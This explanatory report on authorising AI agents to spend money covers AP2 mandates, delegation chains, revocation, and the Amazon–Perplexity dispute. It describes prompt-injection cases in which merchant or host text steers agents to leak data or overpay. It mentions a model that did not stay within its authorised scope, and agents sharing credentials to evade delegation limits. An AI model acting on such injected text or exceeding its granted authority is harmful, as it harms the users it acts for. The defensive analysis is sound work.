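Prices can change between the search and the payment. If the rental site adds a $35 cleaning fee to the $640 flat, AP2's fingerprint no longer matches and the agent has to sign again, but the new price of $675 is over Maya's $650 limit, so the booking fails. She could set the limit at $700, but then the agent could accept a price of $699 without asking her.

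Currency also complicates spending limits. AP2 requires a payment to be in the same currency as the limit, so an agent with a limit in dollars couldn't pay for a flat in Lisbon priced in euros, even if it were cheap. On a blockchain, a limit in digital dollars keeps roughly the same value, but a limit of half an ether, Ethereum's own currency, could be worth far more or less by the time the agent pays.

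Hotels and car-hire firms also complicate spending limits, because they often reserve a deposit and settle the final amount later. A limit that counts a $200 deposit as spending may block a payment for dinner, but if it ignores the deposit, a later charge for damage could take Maya over her budget.

### Changing limits and reversing payments

| | Card token | AP2 mandate | Smart account |
|---|---|---|---|
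| Who can change the limit | Maya, through an app; her bank can also block the token | Maya, by signing a new mandate | Maya, with the main key |
| Who can reverse a payment | The merchant, or her bank after a dispute | Depends on how the agent paid | Only the recipient, unless the money is in escrow |
| What a hijacked agent can take | What is left of the limit | Whatever fits her unexpired mandates | What is left of the limit |
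| What the merchant learns | A substitute card number | The basket and her conditions for it | An address with a public payment history |

With the same $1,500 limit, a hijacked agent can spend the same amount through a card token or a smart account. Maya might recover the money if it was spent through the card, because Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. However, Myle notes in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments* that the launch materials don't fully explain what happens when the agent makes the mistake. With a smart account, she would have to rely on the thief to return the money. That is a reason to set blockchain limits lower and to use escrow for anything as large as a flat.

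AP2 doesn't move money, so it can't refund a payment. Its mandates and receipts are evidence of what each side approved, which could help Maya in a card dispute but would not reverse a blockchain payment. Short expiry times reduce the risk from a stolen agent key. The specification recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish, and the open mandates in its examples last one hour. Maya's price watch would need a mandate lasting several days, so a thief would have more time to use a stolen key.

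When Maya lets the agent buy on its own, AP2 reveals more about her than an ordinary checkout would, because other companies have to check her conditions. AP2 limits this by dividing the information between them. The rental site receives her conditions for the basket but not her $650 maximum, which goes to the credential provider and the payment processor. The credential provider gets only a fingerprint of the basket, so it doesn't learn which flat she chose, just as in an ordinary card payment. But AP2 lets a merchant act as its own payment processor, and a large site that did so could apparently read the maximum and learn how much more she would have paid.

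A blockchain payment shows the host the address of Maya's account, though not her name, and anyone can look up the account's balance and past payments. She could open a separate account for each trip, but a transfer from her main account would link the two. With Wallet, the merchant gets only the substitute card number and whatever she provides for the booking. OpenAI, which runs the agent, has a record of the items, price and seller for every purchase she approves.

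## Passing authority to further agents and taking it back

An agent may pass part of its job to other agents. Maya's trip agent, for example, might hire one agent to find flights and another to find hotels. Both need some of the authority she gave the trip agent, and they may pass some of it on to agents she has never heard of. She needs to limit what all of them can do and to withdraw their authority if something goes wrong.

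Under a rule called attenuation, an agent can pass on no more authority than it has. If the trip agent can spend $1,500 by 10 June, it can let the flight agent spend $700 by tomorrow, but not $2,000.

### How a service checks a chain of tokens

A service can enforce attenuation if each grant is a signed token that refers to the one before it. Suppose the flight agent hires a third agent to choose a seat:

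| Token | Signed by | Issued to | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya | Trip agent | Travel bookings, at most $1,500, until 10 June |
| 2 | Trip agent | Flight agent | Flights only, at most $700, for 24 hours |
| 3 | Flight agent | Seat agent | A seat on one flight, at most $40, for one hour |

The seat agent asks the airline for a $30 seat. It signs the request with its own key and attaches all three tokens. The airline then makes these checks:

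1. Maya's key, which the airline has on file, signed the first token.
2. The key named in each token signed the next token, and the key named in the last one signed the request.
3. No token has expired, and nobody has revoked one.
4. The request meets the restrictions in every token.

The last check prevents an agent from widening its authority. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sets of actions that the three tokens allow, the seat agent can do only what is in

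A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃.

Adding another token can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the flight agent had written $2,000 into the third token, the $700 limit in the second would still apply.

UCAN, short for User Controlled Authorization Network, is a design of this kind. Macaroons get the same result with hashes. The trip agent adds its restriction by turning the tag t₁ into t₂ = H(t₁, c₂), and the flight agent turns that into t₃ = H(t₂, c₃). Bucci and colleagues note that signatures take more computing than hashes, especially in long chains. But anyone with the public keys can check a signed chain, whereas checking a macaroon requires the airline's secret key. A signed chain also shows who passed authority to whom. If the seat agent misuses its grant, Maya can turn to whoever is responsible for the trip agent, and they can turn to whoever is responsible for the flight agent.

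### Why narrow limits can still add up

The attenuation check compares a token only with the ones above it in its own chain. If an agent with a $1,000 limit creates five helpers with $1,000 limits, every token passes the check, but together the helpers can spend $5,000. If each helper creates five more agents with the same limit, the 25 newest agents can together spend $25,000.

Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one carefully checks its own spending. In an example from *Global Coherence* (2026), two agents share a budget of 10 and each spends 6. Each seems to be within the limit because it can't see what the other has spent. To prevent this, either someone has to split the budget in advance or the agents have to share one running total of their spending.

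| | Budget split in advance | One shared meter |
|---|---|---|
| Idle funds | Each agent's unused share | None set aside for particular agents |
| Delay | None when an agent pays | A check before every payment |
| Central control | Only to move money between agents | For every payment |

If the trip agent allots $600 of the $1,500 to flights and $900 to hotels, the flight agent can't buy a $620 ticket, even though the hotel agent needs only $640 and will leave $260 unused. More agents make the waste worse. If five agents are looking for the same $400 ticket and only one will buy it, giving each of them $400 ties up $2,000 and leaves $1,600 unused.

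With a shared meter, both bookings go through for a total of $1,260. But the agents have to wait for the meter to check each payment. If each check takes a tenth of a second, an agent making 2,000 one-cent payments in a row spends 200 seconds waiting. Whoever runs the meter can also see and block every payment, and nobody can pay if it fails.

*ERC-8312*, a draft Ethereum standard, would apply one spending cap to all the grants a principal has made. An agent reserves money before paying, then confirms the payment or cancels the reservation. Only the agent that made a reservation may cancel it. If other agents could cancel it too, a hijacked hotel agent could cancel the flight agent's $620 reservation while that payment was going through, then spend the full $1,500 cap, for a total of $2,120.

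### The Inheritable Agent Mandates proposal

Inheritable Agent Mandates is a 2026 draft proposal for an Ethereum standard that would apply an agent's restrictions to every agent it creates. Its author presented it in the forum thread *ERC-8370*, and it has a prototype on a test network. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026), by the same author, argues that none of the 271 Ethereum proposals it surveys standardises this way of passing on restrictions.

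Each agent would have a mandate that sets its spending cap, expiry date, approved payees and the number of further generations it may create. When an agent creates another, a smart contract would compare the two mandates and reject the new agent if any clause is looser than its parent's. If Maya's agent may create two generations, its helpers may create one, and their helpers none. Descendants would inherit their parent's limits but not its reputation. The mandate would be part of the agent's identity, so an agent that changed a clause would no longer have the identity that services recognise. Freezing an agent would also freeze its descendants.

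The author first presented this as a way to stop agents from escaping their limits by creating copies. A contributor to another draft, ERC-8226, objected that under that standard a new agent has no authority until the principal grants it some. The author accepted this. The proposal's advantage over ERC-8226 is therefore convenience, since helpers could start work within their limits without waiting for Maya.

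The author also concedes that a capable agent could create copies on a blockchain that ignores the mandate. One participant replied that services which check mandates would refuse to deal with such copies, but the copies could still use services that don't check. Anyone who stole the prototype's single "guardian" key would also have complete control, so the author recommends requiring several keys instead.

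The proposal doesn't fully solve the budget problem either. Ten agents under a parent with a €100 cap could each have a €100 cap, so the proposal includes an option to split the parent's budget. In the author's later test, the prototype deducted each new agent's cap only from its immediate parent. This stopped siblings from each getting the full amount, but an agent with a cap of 100 could create a child with 100, which could create another with 100, for a total of 300. To prevent this, the contract would have to deduct the amount from every ancestor.

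The mandate can require an agent to renew a lease to keep running, but the same review found that this safety feature did nothing because the contract never checked the lease and had no function for renewing it. Adding a renewal function would break the rule that restrictions never loosen. The author suggests fixing the number and length of the renewal periods when the agent is created, so that a renewal only uses time already granted.

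### Ways to withdraw authority

The simplest way to withdraw authority is to issue tokens that expire quickly and stop renewing them. If the flight agent's token lasts five minutes, a thief can use it for at most five minutes. But an agent that runs all day needs 288 tokens, and it stops working if it can't reach the issuer.

A revocation list allows longer-lived tokens. The issuer publishes the identifiers of withdrawn tokens, and each service regularly downloads the list. The issuer can remove an entry once that token would have expired anyway, which keeps the list short. The drawback is that a service may be using an old copy. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, estimate the number of actions that could slip through as

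v × (T + d),

where v is the number of actions per second, T is how long a service keeps its copy and d is how long the news takes to arrive. An agent that makes ten requests a second could make 3,100 more after Maya revokes its token if T is 300 seconds and d is 10.

With an online check, the service checks with the issuer that the token is still valid before each action. This gives a current answer, but it adds delay and reveals to the issuer where the agent is active. If the issuer is offline, the service has to either turn away honest agents or risk accepting revoked ones. An online check is probably worth these drawbacks for a $640 booking but not for a one-cent weather forecast.

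### Agents with more than one source of authority

Suppose the flight and hotel agents both hire the same calendar agent, which hires a reminder agent. The flight agent then withdraws its grant. The calendar agent still has authority from the hotel agent, so it and the reminder agent should keep working. A system that revoked everything below the withdrawn grant would stop both.

VERA revokes only the agents that no longer have any valid path from the principal. If R(G) is the set of agents that a chain of valid grants reaches in the graph G, and e is the withdrawn grant, the agents that lose their authority are

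R(G) \ R(G − e),

meaning those that were in the set before the withdrawal but not after it. In this example, nobody loses authority.

If the flight and hotel agents both withdraw their grants, the calendar agent has no valid path left. But a system that checked each withdrawal separately would revoke nobody's authority, because neither withdrawal affects anybody on its own. In Liu and colleagues' tests on random graphs, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

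They also replayed 1,960 single withdrawals in workflows they had built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. Revoking everything below the withdrawn grant was correct in only 35.7% of cases. Revoking only the agents that one organisation could see was correct in only 49.0%, because it missed agents elsewhere. VERA was always correct, but only because the test used VERA's own rule to define the right answer. The workflows were designed for the test, so these figures don't show how often these mistakes would happen in practice. Shared components seem common, since 31 of 47 workflow graphs from open-source applications had at least one.

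VERA assumes that any one valid path is enough, so it doesn't suit a task that two people must both approve. It also relies on other systems to deliver revocations. The calendar agent also must not use the hotel agent's permissions to finish the flight agent's work. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, would let work continue only after a recorded switch to another grant that is sufficient by itself.

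### Disconnected agents and unfinished actions

Agents that lose contact with each other can't safely share the same money. If $100 is left and the flight and hotel agents are disconnected, neither can tell whether the other has spent it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that disconnected agents can safely keep spending only if each was given its own share in advance.

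An agent may also be offline when Maya revokes the authority of the agent that created it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, warn that a later descendant might then present an old grant that still looks valid. A service can refuse the grant if it checks the current status of every ancestor. If the service is offline too, it can't make this check, and the grant could be used until it expires.

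Actions already under way are harder to stop. Suppose the hotel agent has reserved a room, and the hotel will charge Maya's card at midnight. At 11 p.m. she cancels the task. The agent's software confirms the cancellation, the agent shuts down and its token stops working. The hotel charges her anyway, because the order is already in its queue and its system doesn't check the token again. In MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, cancelling a task is only a request, so it doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

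Zhu and Wang propose that each service use a "fence", a final check that blocks any further action under the withdrawn authority. The service also reports what it accepted before the fence went up. Maya would then learn that everything has stopped, that something is still running, or that the status is unknown. A missing reply would never count as proof that the work had stopped. In a small test without real service providers, fences blocked a scheduled action. The action went through in all three runs that only cancelled the task or revoked its authority. A fence can't undo a payment the hotel has already accepted.

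The gap between checking an action and carrying it out can be very short. Ethereum's system for smart accounts can check a whole group of operations before carrying any of them out. A participant in the thread *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* pointed out that if the first operation froze an agent, a later payment by one of its helpers could still go through, because it had already passed its check. To prevent this, the contract needs to check again at the moment of payment.

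Lost replies cause a similar problem for budgets. In an example from Zhu and Wang, two agents share a budget for two purchases, one each. The second agent makes its purchase. The first sends a payment but gets no reply, so the software treats the payment as failed and gives the money to the second agent, which makes another purchase. The first agent's payment then completes, making three purchases on a budget for two. Zhu and Wang's system keeps the money reserved until there is proof that the payment succeeded or failed. If no proof ever arrives, nobody can use that money again. The system stayed within budget in simulated crashes and network failures.

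### Delegation between organisations

If another company runs the hotel agent, Maya's permission layer can't intercept that agent's calls. Her trip agent can send the hotel agent a token with restrictions, but the company's software has to interpret and enforce them. Suppose Maya allows only refundable rooms, and the company's system has a category called "flexible rate", which might mean a refund in cash or a voucher. Unless the two sides share definitions, a program can't check attenuation, because it can't determine whether one permission is narrower than the other.

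Ibrahim and Li define six types of delegation that can make a grant more precise:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Full | The agent can do anything Maya can |
| Scoped | It can only book hotels |
| Conditional | It can book only from a secure computer |
| Depth-bounded | It can hire another agent, but that agent can't hire anyone |
| Temporal | It can book until 10 June |
| Group | It can book only if Maya and her travelling companion both approve |

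A grant can combine several of these. Ibrahim and Li treat delegation as a contract whose conditions the system checks again at each request, so Maya's grant could lapse if the agent moved to an insecure computer. But their design assumes a central system that all the agents can reach and trust, and they leave each field to decide which permissions are narrower than others. Two companies with no common authority would still have to agree on a system to trust and on how to compare permissions.

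Bucci and colleagues think it is impractical for a company to understand the rules of a subcontractor's subcontractor. They suggest that companies that often work together agree on common rules for dealing with each other and keep their own rules internally. Global standards could cover more companies, but they take a long time to develop because companies compete to get their own features included.

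They also object to limits on further delegation, because an agent that is forbidden to hire a helper can share its credentials with one or pass on the helper's requests as its own. The log then shows only the first agent. This would also get around the generation limit in Inheritable Agent Mandates, because the helper would never register as a descendant.

An agent that works for several customers can also mix up their permissions. Suppose the hotel agent can save receipts in Maya's folder and in another customer's. If Maya's trip agent names the other customer's folder, the hotel agent might overwrite the files there, because it has permission to use it. This is called the "confused deputy" problem. To avoid it, the hotel agent should handle each request using only the permission that came with that request.

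Limits on amounts and dates carry over between companies better than most rules, and Maya's bank can enforce them no matter who runs the agent. She would be safer giving the hotel agent a card token with a $700 limit than relying on the agent's company to obey a $700 limit in a delegation token. The bank can't check whether the room is refundable, so she still depends on the agent's company for that.

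## When a permitted action is still the wrong one

Maya's agent buys non-refundable return flights for the wrong weekend. The purchase is permitted because the airline is approved, the agent's token is valid, and the $620 price fits Maya's $1,500 budget. The airline also issues exactly the tickets the agent ordered. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a similar family holiday, in which the agent also picks a hotel 40 minutes from the beach and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Wagman argues that permission to spend does not include permission to judge, and that payment systems can so far verify only the first.

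Maya's instruction may have been ambiguous, the agent may have judged badly, or someone else may have manipulated the agent. The payment record looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, she would need to know what she asked for, what the agent read and which alternatives it considered.

### Ambiguous instructions and poor judgement

If Maya asked for "a weekend in mid-June", she may have meant the second weekend while the agent chose the third. People will probably leave a lot unsaid when they delegate shopping. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) studies agents that get a description of the customer in words, without numerical limits. It cites earlier work that found systematic biases in what agents buy. An agent may therefore fill the gaps in a request with preferences that aren't the customer's.

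Even a precise instruction can be impossible to apply. In an example from *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), an agent has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page lists a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge, but it doesn't mention tax, so the agent can read the whole page and still not know whether the stay fits the budget.

Poor judgement is a different problem, because the agent had the information or could have found it. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests whether agents buy the best product for the user on sites whose owners would rather sell something else. One failure it tests for is stopping the search too early. If Maya's agent takes the first $620 flight and misses one for $410 on the next page, checking the fare against her budget won't reveal the mistake. Sites can also mislead without lying, for example by adding fees late in the purchase.

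The agent's supplier might have a conflict of interest too. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but if a supplier later earned money from merchants, it would have a reason to favour them, and Maya couldn't see that reason.

OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A permission layer could block such a model's unauthorised actions, but it couldn't make the model choose well among the authorised ones.

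### The confused deputy

Manipulation relies on the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority gets a program that has it to act for them. For example, a host who can't read Maya's mailbox could put text in his listing that leads her agent, which does have access, to send him her messages. The mailbox provider would receive a valid request from an authorised agent.

The usual remedy is to use only the permission that came with each request. That doesn't help here because the host makes no separate request. In a prompt injection like this one, his text reaches the same language model as Maya's instructions, and the agent has her permissions whichever it follows.

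Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of the model. They separate the question of who gave authority to whom from the question of where each piece of text came from. Maya's agent needs permission to read her mailbox, but anyone who knows her address can put text there. A permission layer that checks only the agent's authority will miss the attack.

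An agent that ignored every outside instruction would be unable to do many tasks. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a website that emails a one-time code and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page. Zhou and Zhang suggest that outside information may inform a decision without granting authority. On this view, the agent could use the code to finish a login that Maya asked for, but the email couldn't authorise the agent to log in anywhere else.

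### Tests of payment agents

Researchers have often targeted AP2, the protocol that records a user's limits in signed mandates. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. A dishonest merchant got its product ranked first in all ten trials, even though this clearly contradicted the request in six of them. A dishonest user obtained another customer's data twice in ten other trials. The signatures remained valid in every trial. The test was small and covered only one shopping task.

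Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested AP2's sample agent with a wider range of attacks. In each attack, a dishonest merchant controlled only the text of its product listing.

| What the attack achieved | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| The signed cart did not match what the user saw | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
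| The agent recommended a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The users were fictional, and the agent obtained descriptions of their cards, not full card numbers. The researchers also improved the wording of the attacks over several rounds, so the table shows what a persistent attacker might achieve. In the first round, the payment lookup succeeded only 32% of the time and the altered cart 14%. AP2's vendor accepted the payment-lookup problem as a moderate-severity bug and was still working on a fix.

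Steering an agent to a more expensive product is especially hard to detect. The merchant makes a false factual claim but gives no instruction, so training a model to ignore commands in web pages doesn't help. The cart then contains a real product at its displayed price. Louck and colleagues repeated this attack on 17 Google models and two from other companies.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
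| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

More capable Google models were not safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist every attack at first, but only because a length limit cut off its answers before it named a product. Claude Opus 5 usually checked the claim with the merchant, suggested another option, or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. This shows that a model can learn to treat a merchant's claim as something to verify.

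The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected their strongest false claim in all eight trials where they pasted the claim into the chat, and accepted it in all twelve where the assistant read it on a web page. The assistant's filter seems to protect against text from the user, but a shopping agent gets most of its text from merchants.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses across all of AP2 version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate*. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-rated threats. The ratings involve considerable judgement. For example, manipulating what an agent reads before anyone signs scored 7.2 out of 10, just above the 7.0 threshold for a high rating. Lowering one of the ten agent-related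 factors by half a point would have reduced the score to 6.9, or medium.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

If a model can't reliably recognise manipulation, the software around it can keep outside text away from the part that chooses actions. Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent into two models for this purpose in 2023. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works, which for Maya's flight confirmation would be as follows:

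1. A planning model reads Maya's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of her emails. It writes a short program that finds the airline's message, extracts the flight date and adds it to her calendar.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the message.
3. A second model reads the message and extracts the date. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
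4. The software labels the date as coming from an email. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against any rules about where such data may go.

A hostile email could supply a false date, but it couldn't make the agent forward Maya's inbox, because the program has no step for that. It could still influence a choice that the program allows. If the program books a new flight whenever the old one is cancelled, a false cancellation notice triggers a purchase. If the program books whichever flat the second model recommends, a host's false claim can change which flat is booked.

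Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They adapted the AgentDojo tasks that Shi and colleagues used for Progent and attempted 949 attacks per model in each set-up.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
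| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When each agent ran CaMeL, the attacks that still got through all exploited messages between agents. Suppose Maya's trip agent copies a host's text into its instructions to the hotel agent. The hotel agent's planning model treats those instructions as trusted, so it may follow commands in the host's text. The extended version of CaMeL sends outside text through a separate channel that the next planning model can't read.

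GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. GPT-5.5 also accepted the false product claims in 41.1% of Louck and colleagues' trials.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program before it receives any data, so it can't add a step when something unexpected happens. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Extending the protection to messages between agents lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for those two models.

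Some failures resembled Maya's wrong weekend. When a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby ones instead. The main agent had already committed to its program, so it carried on without noticing. Committing to a program in advance is a defence against manipulation, but it can make some errors of judgement more likely.

ToolFence checks each tool call but lets the agent revise its plan as it works. Before the agent reads anything, a separate model turns the user's request into rules, including where each important value may come from. If Maya asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the recipient's account number must come from the bill she named. If an attacker substitutes another account number, the payment fails the check, even though the tool and the amount are unchanged. If a task needs a step that the rules don't cover, another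 isolated model decides whether to allow it.

Li and colleagues compared the two systems with Qwen3-max as the agent's model. The long attacks come from AgentLAB, a separate set of tests in which the harmful step becomes possible only after several legitimate ones.

| | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | Long attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
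| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 29.4% |

ToolFence was also faster than CaMeL. On the timed tasks, it took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. ToolFence's developers ran this comparison themselves, so independent tests would be useful. ToolFence was weakest against the long attacks, nearly three in ten of which still succeeded.

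In a test with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, removing the source checks on argument values raised the share of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%. But source checks alone did not adequately control the extra permissions that ToolFence grants during a task. On a set of banking actions, grants that checked only the tool and the source let through 84.5% of unauthorised actions. Limiting each grant to one stage of the task reduced this to 45.2%, and limiting how often the agent could use it reduced the figure to 6.0%. These tests deliberately included repeated actions and actions at the wrong stage, which partly explains why the limits helped so much.

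### When permitted actions combine to cause harm

Suppose Maya lets her agent read her mail and post questions on a public travel forum. The agent reads a message from her hospital, then asks the forum which flats are convenient for someone recovering from surgery. She permitted both actions, but together they reveal her medical history. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read a document doesn't include permission to pass it on. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on combined actions among the main gaps in current systems.

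Maya could try to forbid harmful combinations one by one, but 20 kinds of action can form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered sequences of three, even if no action repeats. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system records what an agent has done in a session and rejects prohibited combinations. Its guarantee holds only if someone has chosen adequate restrictions and the system evaluates actions one at a time.

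Labelling data avoids the need to list every sequence. If the agent writes a summary s from an email e and a web page w, the summary inherits both sets of labels:

L(s) = L(e) ∪ L(w).

A rule that keeps anything labelled "private mail" off public sites would then stop the forum post, however many steps came between the mail and the post. But strict labels also block useful work. Maya's travel dates come from her private calendar, and the agent has to give them to the host. She would need an exception for dates sent to the rental site, and an attacker might exploit each exception.

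Labels can also miss information that affects a choice without appearing in the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that CaMeL may label a value as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition. A similar gap could affect privacy. If the agent posts "Are there any flats near the clinic?" only when Maya's mail mentions surgery, the post reveals something about her mail even though it contains none of the text.

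Some harmful combinations of permitted actions don't involve private data. An agent might cancel Maya's refundable hotel booking before confirming that the replacement is available. To prevent this, the permission layer needs a rule about the order of steps.

### Mandates that state a purpose

Wagman proposes that mandates record the user's priorities, the trade-offs she accepts and the situations in which the agent must ask her. Software could check some of these conditions if the seller supplied the right information.

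| What Maya might write | What software could check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $1,500 | The total price | Nothing, if the price includes all charges |
| Travel on the second weekend in June | The dates on the ticket | Whether a late Friday flight suits her |
| Ask me before buying anything non-refundable | A refund field signed by the airline | Whether a voucher counts as a refund |
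| Pay up to $80 more for a quiet flat | The price difference | Whether the flat is quiet |
| Make it a relaxing trip | Nothing | Everything |

Numbers can express some trade-offs. Suppose Maya would pay $40 to save an hour of travel, so the agent should minimise

price + 40 × hours.

If Maya would pay $40 to save an hour of travel, the agent should choose a $620 flight that takes five hours over a $500 flight that takes nine, because the totals are $820 and $860 once her time is included. Software can check that the agent chose the best of the flights it found, but not whether it searched widely enough or whether Maya would still pay $40 an hour if she were travelling alone. Where information is missing, as with the resort's tax, the software should treat the condition as unconfirmed and have the agent ask her.

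Louck and colleagues applied AP2's limits to manipulated purchases that models had accepted. A list of approved recipients blocked all 634 payments to the wrong recipient, and a price ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling missed all 597 unwanted extras because they didn't raise the total. Comparing the cart with the original listing would catch them. AP2's sample agent for purchases that a user confirms in person sets none of these limits.

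Neither AP2's signatures nor comparing the cart with the listing can detect that a false claim influenced the choice of product. The comparison rejected none of the 68 affected carts. Louck and colleagues therefore propose that the agent ask for confirmation whenever it selects something more expensive than the cheapest match. That rule would have flagged all 68 carts, but it would also have interrupted all 16 legitimate premium purchases without a stated budget. It would have interrupted none of the eight with a stated budget.

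An agent that treats a budget as approval for any price below it can be misled into overpaying without exceeding the budget. If Maya set a limit of $650, a false claim could lead her agent to choose a $640 flat over a $500 one without asking her. She could prevent much of this by requiring the agent to ask before paying over $50 more than the cheapest suitable flat, but someone would still have to judge which flats are suitable.

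A second model could make some of these judgements. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, having a model compare every action with the user's request reduced successful attacks from 45.4% to 7.0%, but the agent took 3.6 times as long. The test measured attacks, so it doesn't show whether such a model would detect an innocent mistake about dates. For an expensive, non-refundable flight, the agent would do better to show Maya the dates and ask before it pays.

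## Whether services may refuse agents, and who pays for mistakes

Maya can authorise her agent to use her account on the rental site, but the site may still refuse the agent. In 2026 Amazon and several large US banks tried to keep out their own customers' agents.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent called the Assistant. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Assistant shops by taking screenshots of what the user sees and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the page. The user's own browser then sends the requests to Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this, and Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant's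 traffic.

In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained about this concealment. It also objected that Perplexity, in its terms, claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for their security. Amazon argued that shoppers also got worse service because the Assistant didn't offer to add products to an existing delivery. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

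Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Perplexity also suggested that Amazon had a commercial motive, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertising Amazon shows its customers (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*).

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought users' permission made no difference without Amazon's. An appeals court had ruled similarly in 2016. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that it let Facebook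 revoke access for a company called Power Ventures, even though users had willingly shared their passwords.

The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban on the Assistant on 4 August. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the Assistant is only a tool. In their view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site, because the user's browser contacts it. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals just for using an AI browser. At a hearing in June, one judge had suggested that the user might instead be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reports.

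The decision is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying that its decision does not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Ropes & Gray notes that the result might be different for an agent that contacts a shop directly from its supplier's servers. The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, and a contract claim can succeed even if a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ won a ruling that collecting public LinkedIn pages was not hacking, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

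On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected a further attempt to block the Assistant. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It also blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon told shoppers in a popup that unauthorised agents violate conditions the shoppers had agreed to. It said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see people's passwords.

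In the latest ruling, a California judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

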